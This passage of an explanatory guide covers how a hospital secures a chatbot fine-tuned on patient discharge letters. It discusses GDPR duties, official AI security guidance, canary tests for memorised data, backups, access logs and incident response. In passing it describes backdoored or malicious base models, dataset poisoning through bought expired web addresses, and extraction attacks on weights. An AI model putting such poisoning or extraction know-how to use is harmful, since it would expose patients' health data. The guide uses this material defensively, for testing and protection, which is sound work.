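| Another clinic wants a copy | Both need a legal basis for sharing patient data | The GDPR does not restrict the transfer of the weights |
| A thief copies the weights | This is probably a personal data breach | The theft of the weights is not a personal data breach in itself |

It is unclear how the hospital should answer an access request that covers the weights, because the hospital cannot look up Mrs Novak's entry in them. It could prompt the model with her name and report the results, but some might be invented. The EDPB points out that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate, so a false diagnosis linked to her name may also be her personal data.

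Patients do not always have a right to erasure. Hospitals usually have to keep medical records for a set period, but that duty is a poor reason to keep an extra copy of a letter for training a model. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a hospital that erases a patient's data also has to tell everyone who received the data from it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That could include a clinic that received the model.

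Transferring the model is riskier than an ordinary software licence suggests. The GDPR bans most uses of health data unless a specific exception applies, and an exception that covers Mrs Novak's treatment may not cover sending her data to another clinic inside a chatbot. There could also be a copyright problem if the public model the hospital started from has memorised song lyrics, because the Munich court's reasoning implies that a German clinic would be storing a copy of them on its server. However, neither Munich case was against an organisation that had merely downloaded a model.

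The GDPR's rules on data breaches do not mention models. Article 33 requires the hospital to report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell patients as well if the risk to them is high. Under the EDPB's test, the theft of a model that isn't anonymous would be a breach. Even then, the hospital might not have to report it if careful tests showed that the thief was very unlikely to learn anything about a patient.

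A hospital that has never tested whether personal data can be extracted from its model would have three days to find out. Reporting the theft and adding details later, which Article 33 allows, would usually be safer. If the thief took only an encrypted file without the key, the hospital might not have to tell patients. The hospital also has to check what else the intruder reached, because stolen letters or chat logs are personal data whether or not the model is.

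The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to require reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches and to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The 72-hour deadline applies unless that proposal becomes law.

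## How can an organisation secure a model as both software and data?

An organisation has to keep attackers out of the programs that run its model and treat the weights as a possible copy of the training data. Official guidance covers the software side in much more detail, so the hospital would have to work out part of the data side itself.

### What official guidance covers

Four publications are good starting points. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) covers risks from suppliers of data, models and software. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, concentrates on the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, covers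 the stages from a model's training data to the finished application. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts the general security framework of NIST, the US standards institute, to AI.

| Guidance | The model as software | The model as a holder of data |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Safe file formats, checksums, malware scans, a list of components | Warns of extraction, membership inference and model inversion; advises removing or disguising sensitive data before training |
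| NSA | Digital signatures, trusted computers, assurances from model developers | Data masking and differential privacy; outputs classified at the level of the inputs |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Signed checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), code review by two people | Differential privacy, output filters, regular privacy audits |
| Megas and colleagues | Patches, tracked settings, tested backups | A model is generally as sensitive as its training data |

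All of these are recommendations. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) leaves each organisation to choose measures based on its own risk assessment. NIST's framework is voluntary, and the NIST text is still a preliminary draft. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page (SI stands for "super intelligence", NIST's term there for AI), the public comment period has closed and the institute is reviewing the comments. The hospital's binding duties come from data protection law and its contracts.

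The NSA's advice on outputs leaves a gap if "input" means only the prompt. A nurse who asks for an example of a discharge letter has typed nothing sensitive, but the answer may contain part of Mrs Novak's letter. The agency's advice on secure deletion covers storage drives, so the hospital could follow it exactly and still keep model weights that had memorised some of the letters.

The Australian guidance of October 2025 describes training data exposure well but gives no method of testing for it and does not mention checkpoints or backups. Agencies from seven other countries joined a revision in March 2026. The revision added quarantine and testing of AI data before full adoption, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). This helps keep out harmful data but does much less to prevent private data from leaking.

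### Recording where everything came from

Software bills of materials, the lists of dependencies that software teams keep, can also cover models and data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended this in 2023, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for such lists. These include a model's lineage and the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and supplement the usual list of software components, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). SecurityWeek quotes the agencies as saying the elements are not mandatory.

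The hospital's list could look like this:

| Entry | What the hospital records | When it needs the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Name, version, source, checksum | Someone reports a backdoor in that model |
| Software | Versions of the loader and the model server | Someone reports a flaw in one of them |
| Data | Which letters, from which wards and years, and what the filters removed | The hospital classifies the model |
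| Training run | Date, settings, version of the dataset | The hospital repeats the run without one patient's letters |
| Copies | Every checkpoint, backup and compressed version, and everyone who received one | The hospital withdraws the model |

Checksums matter most for data from the web. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the NSA warns that an attacker can buy expired addresses on such a list and put harmful content there. For one large image dataset, an effective attack could cost as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher recorded a checksum for each item, the hospital can discard any item that has changed.

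The list can leak private information. Anyone who sees an index of the patients whose letters the hospital used can check whether a particular patient is in the data without attacking the model. Even a checksum of a single letter lets someone who has a copy of that letter confirm that it was in the data. The hospital should keep the patient index private and give other clinics only a description of the dataset and a single checksum for all of it.

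### Before any training

The hospital should choose a public model that is in the safetensors format and needs no custom code. This also reduces a threat that the Australian Signals Directorate describes, in which an attacker hides pieces of malware among a model's weights. The pieces do nothing until a program reassembles them, and a model without custom code doesn't include such a program.

Engineers should first run the model on a computer with no network connection or patient data. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which operations a normal run performs, so that engineers can investigate if the program later opens an unexpected file or network connection. These precautions do not rule out a malicious base model that captures letters during training. The NSA therefore advises asking the developer for assurances about the model's training data, and being cautious if there are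 none.

The next step is to find out whether the hospital needs fine-tuning. It could use retrieval to give the unmodified model 200 patients' records, add a few example letters about invented patients, and ask doctors to rate the model's draft letters. If most drafts need only light editing, the hospital has little reason to put real patients' letters into the model's weights.

If the hospital does fine-tune the model, the statement by Megas and colleagues gives a sensible starting classification. If even one letter in 10,000 comes from the psychiatric ward, the weights get that ward's classification, because nobody yet knows which letters the model has retained. Megas and colleagues also count the data a model can access while in use. At the hospital this is the retrieval database, so the running chatbot may need a stricter classification than the weights file.

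### Testing for leakage with canaries

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends regular privacy audits of a model's responses. A canary test is a practical way to do this because the hospital knows exactly what it planted.

Suppose the hospital adds 300 letters to its training data, each about a different fictitious patient and containing a nine-digit phone number from a random generator. For each patient, the same generator also produces 999 comparison numbers that never enter the data. After training, an engineer gives the model each letter up to the phone number and computes the model's probability for each of the 1,000 numbers.

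If the model has retained nothing about the planted number, that number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. Among 300 patients, chance alone produces an average of 0.3 first places, and three or more only about 0.4% of the time. Three first places would therefore be good evidence of memorisation.

The planted and comparison numbers have to come from the same generator. If an engineer plants 123456789 and compares it with random numbers, it may rank first just because it is easy to predict.

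Phone numbers are a poor stand-in for diagnoses, so the hospital should also assign each fictitious patient a diagnosis at random from a list of 50 and compare it with the other 49. The rest of the letter must give no clue to the diagnosis. By chance alone, the assigned diagnosis would rank first for about six of 300 patients, with about a 2% probability of 12 or more.

Real patients may have many letters, so the hospital could add 30 fictitious patients with five letters each and ten with twenty each, bringing the total to 650 made-up letters. That many would teach the chatbot false information, so they belong in a trial run. The hospital can then train the released version on the real letters with the same settings, although the two models will not retain exactly the same things.

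The ranking detects traces that a chatbot user might never see. To measure what a user could obtain, the engineer should also send each opening to the chatbot many times, say 1,000, and search the answers for the planted details.

If none of n planted details appears, the hospital can calculate a 95% upper limit on the leak rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 30 canaries the limit is about 10%, and with 300 it is about 1%, which is still 100 of the 10,000 letters. To get the limit down to 0.1%, or ten letters, the hospital would need about 3,000 canaries, nearly a third as many as it has real letters.

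Even this limit holds only if the planted details leak independently of one another and as easily as real ones. Details about a real patient with a rare illness, or with a name the public model already learned from the web, may be easier to extract than the planted ones. The limit also applies only to the prompts the engineer tried, so it does not cover better extraction methods or a tampered model's secret instruction.

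### When the strict classification is excessive

There is a reasonable objection to classifying every model like its raw data. Suppose the hospital forecasts how many beds it will need with a model that has 12 weights, trained on ten years of patient records. At four bytes each, the weights take up 48 bytes, which is less than this sentence. They can't contain a discharge letter, and locking them up like the archive would protect almost nothing. (A weight that depends on a single patient could still disclose something about that patient.)

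Strict classification could also defeat the chatbot's purpose. Few doctors are allowed to read every letter in the archive, so few could use a chatbot that had the same access rules. The hospital might then be tempted to widen access to the archive, which would be worse for patients than a moderately leaky chatbot. Megas and colleagues write that a model has the sensitivity of its data "in general", which leaves room for exceptions.

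A workable rule is for the organisation to start with the strict classification and relax it for one group at a time. Whether to relax it for a group depends on how sensitive the letters are, who is in the group, and what tests have found using the kind of access the group would get.

| Who would get access | Ordinary letters | Especially sensitive letters, such as psychiatric ones |
|---|---|---|
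| Staff who may already read all the letters | Allow after software security checks | Allow after software security checks |
| Other staff, through a login | Allow if repeated sampling reveals no planted or real details | Require the same result from a much larger test, or leave the letters out of training |
| Patients, through a login | Also require that deliberate extraction attacks fail, and limit daily questions | Leave the letters out |
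| Another organisation that would receive the weights | Also require tests that use the weights, and a reason to expect little memorisation, such as differential privacy | Leave the letters out |

After a confirmed leak of a real record, the hospital should return the model to the strict classification until it finds the cause. The bottom row requires more than clean test results because the hospital cannot recall weights after sharing them. The bed forecast would pass easily because a model with 12 weights is unlikely to memorise much.

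### Checkpoints, backups and other copies

Fine-tuning produces more files than the one the hospital deploys. The training program may save a checkpoint after every pass through the letters. If the engineers use LoRA, they also produce an adapter, a small file of additional weights, and perhaps a merged version that combines it with the public model. Someone may then make a four-bit version to run on a cheaper server. Each of these files may retain the same letters, and the nightly backup may copy all of them.

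The classification therefore has to cover every file in this family. Test results for one file may not apply to another. Compression can restore facts that unlearning suppressed, so the four-bit version needs its own leakage test. Checkpoints often also contain running averages of recent gradients, which the training program calculated from the letters.

Security and privacy advice conflict over backups. Megas and colleagues recommend protected, regularly tested backups of validated models and clean training data, so that organisations can recover quickly from poisoning. But each model backup also copies any training data the weights have retained. The hospital can keep one validated copy of each version it has put into service and delete the intermediate checkpoints once the new version has passed its tests.

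Encryption makes later deletion easier. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends encrypting checkpoints. If the hospital uses a different key for each version of the model, it can destroy one key and make every backup of that version unreadable, including tapes stored off site. The NSA recommends the same technique for drives. Destroying the key doesn't work if anyone has kept a decrypted copy or a second copy of the key.

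Restoring an old version of a model can also bring deleted data back. Suppose the hospital retrains its model without Mrs Novak's letters in March, and an attacker damages the new version in May. Restoring the February backup would put a model trained on her letters back into use. The bill of materials should therefore mark the versions that predate a deletion, so that nobody in a hurry restores one by mistake.

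### Access limits and logs

Very few people need the weights file. For everyone else, a daily limit on questions makes weakly memorised text hard to obtain. At 200 questions a day, one person would need about four years for a 95% chance of seeing a passage that appears once in 100,000 answers. A passage that appears once in 200 answers would take only three days, so testing is still necessary. An intruder with 100 stolen accounts could cut the four years to about 15 days. The hospital should therefore watch for similar questions across accounts and for heavy use of any single account.

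The log should record who asked, the prompt, the answer, any retrieved passages, the model version and the sampling settings. Without the version and settings, an investigator may be unable to reproduce a leak. Megas and colleagues also recommend recording the dataset version and training settings for each model.

A full log is another store of patient data. Microsoft notes that privacy-protective defaults leave investigators with less evidence. The hospital could keep the text of prompts and answers for 90 days in an encrypted store that only investigators can open, and keep the times, account names and model versions for longer. With the text deleted, it would be unable to check the wording of an answer from four months ago.

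### Two incidents

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw that lets outsiders take control of the hospital's model server. A month later, a nurse drafting another patient's letter finds two sentences from Mrs Novak's letter in the draft.

| | Flaw in the model server | Mrs Novak's letter in an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What to find out first | Whether anyone used the flaw | Whether the text came from the weights, the prompt, the retrieval database or the agent's notes |
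| Containment | Disconnect the server and preserve its logs | Withdraw the chatbot and save the prompt, answer and settings |
| Repair | Install the fix, rebuild the server if an intruder got in, and replace its passwords and keys | Correct the access rules if the database was the source; retrain if the weights were |
| Checking the repair | Run the old attack against the new version | Sample many answers and repeat the leakage tests |
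| Notification | Depends on what an intruder reached | One patient's details have already reached a reader, so assess this immediately |

If complete logs show that nobody used the server flaw, the update ends the incident and the hospital may have nobody to notify. If an intruder did get in, the engineers should compare the weights with their recorded checksum and check whether the intruder copied them. A matching checksum shows that the file is unchanged, but not that nobody copied it. The hospital can then use the earlier leakage tests to give its regulator some evidence of what a thief could extract.

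The leaked letter is harder to investigate because, as Microsoft points out, a model may answer the same prompt differently the next day. If Mrs Novak's sentences appear in one answer out of 500, an engineer who repeats the prompt 20 times has a 96% chance of not seeing them. The engineer would need about 1,500 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing them. The engineer should also search the log for other patients' letters in earlier answers, since the nurse may only have been the first person to notice.

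The Coalition for Secure AI's containment measures include returning to an earlier version of a model. This works well if an attacker has damaged the newest version. It may not help with Mrs Novak's letter, because last year's chatbot was probably trained on it too. The safe fallback is the public model without fine-tuning, or the template that doctors used before the hospital had a chatbot. A filter that blocks her name is at best a temporary fix, and it doesn't protect the other patients.

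Megas and colleagues describe recovery as ranging from restoring data or updating software to complete retraining. For the hospital, retraining means fine-tuning the public model again, but using the same letters and settings would probably reproduce the leak. The engineers have to change something, such as keeping fewer letters per patient or removing more details, and then run the canary test again.

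The hospital should decide in advance who can take the chatbot offline at any hour. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer carries it out. Any other clinic that runs a copy also needs a named contact, because the hospital cannot switch off that copy itself.
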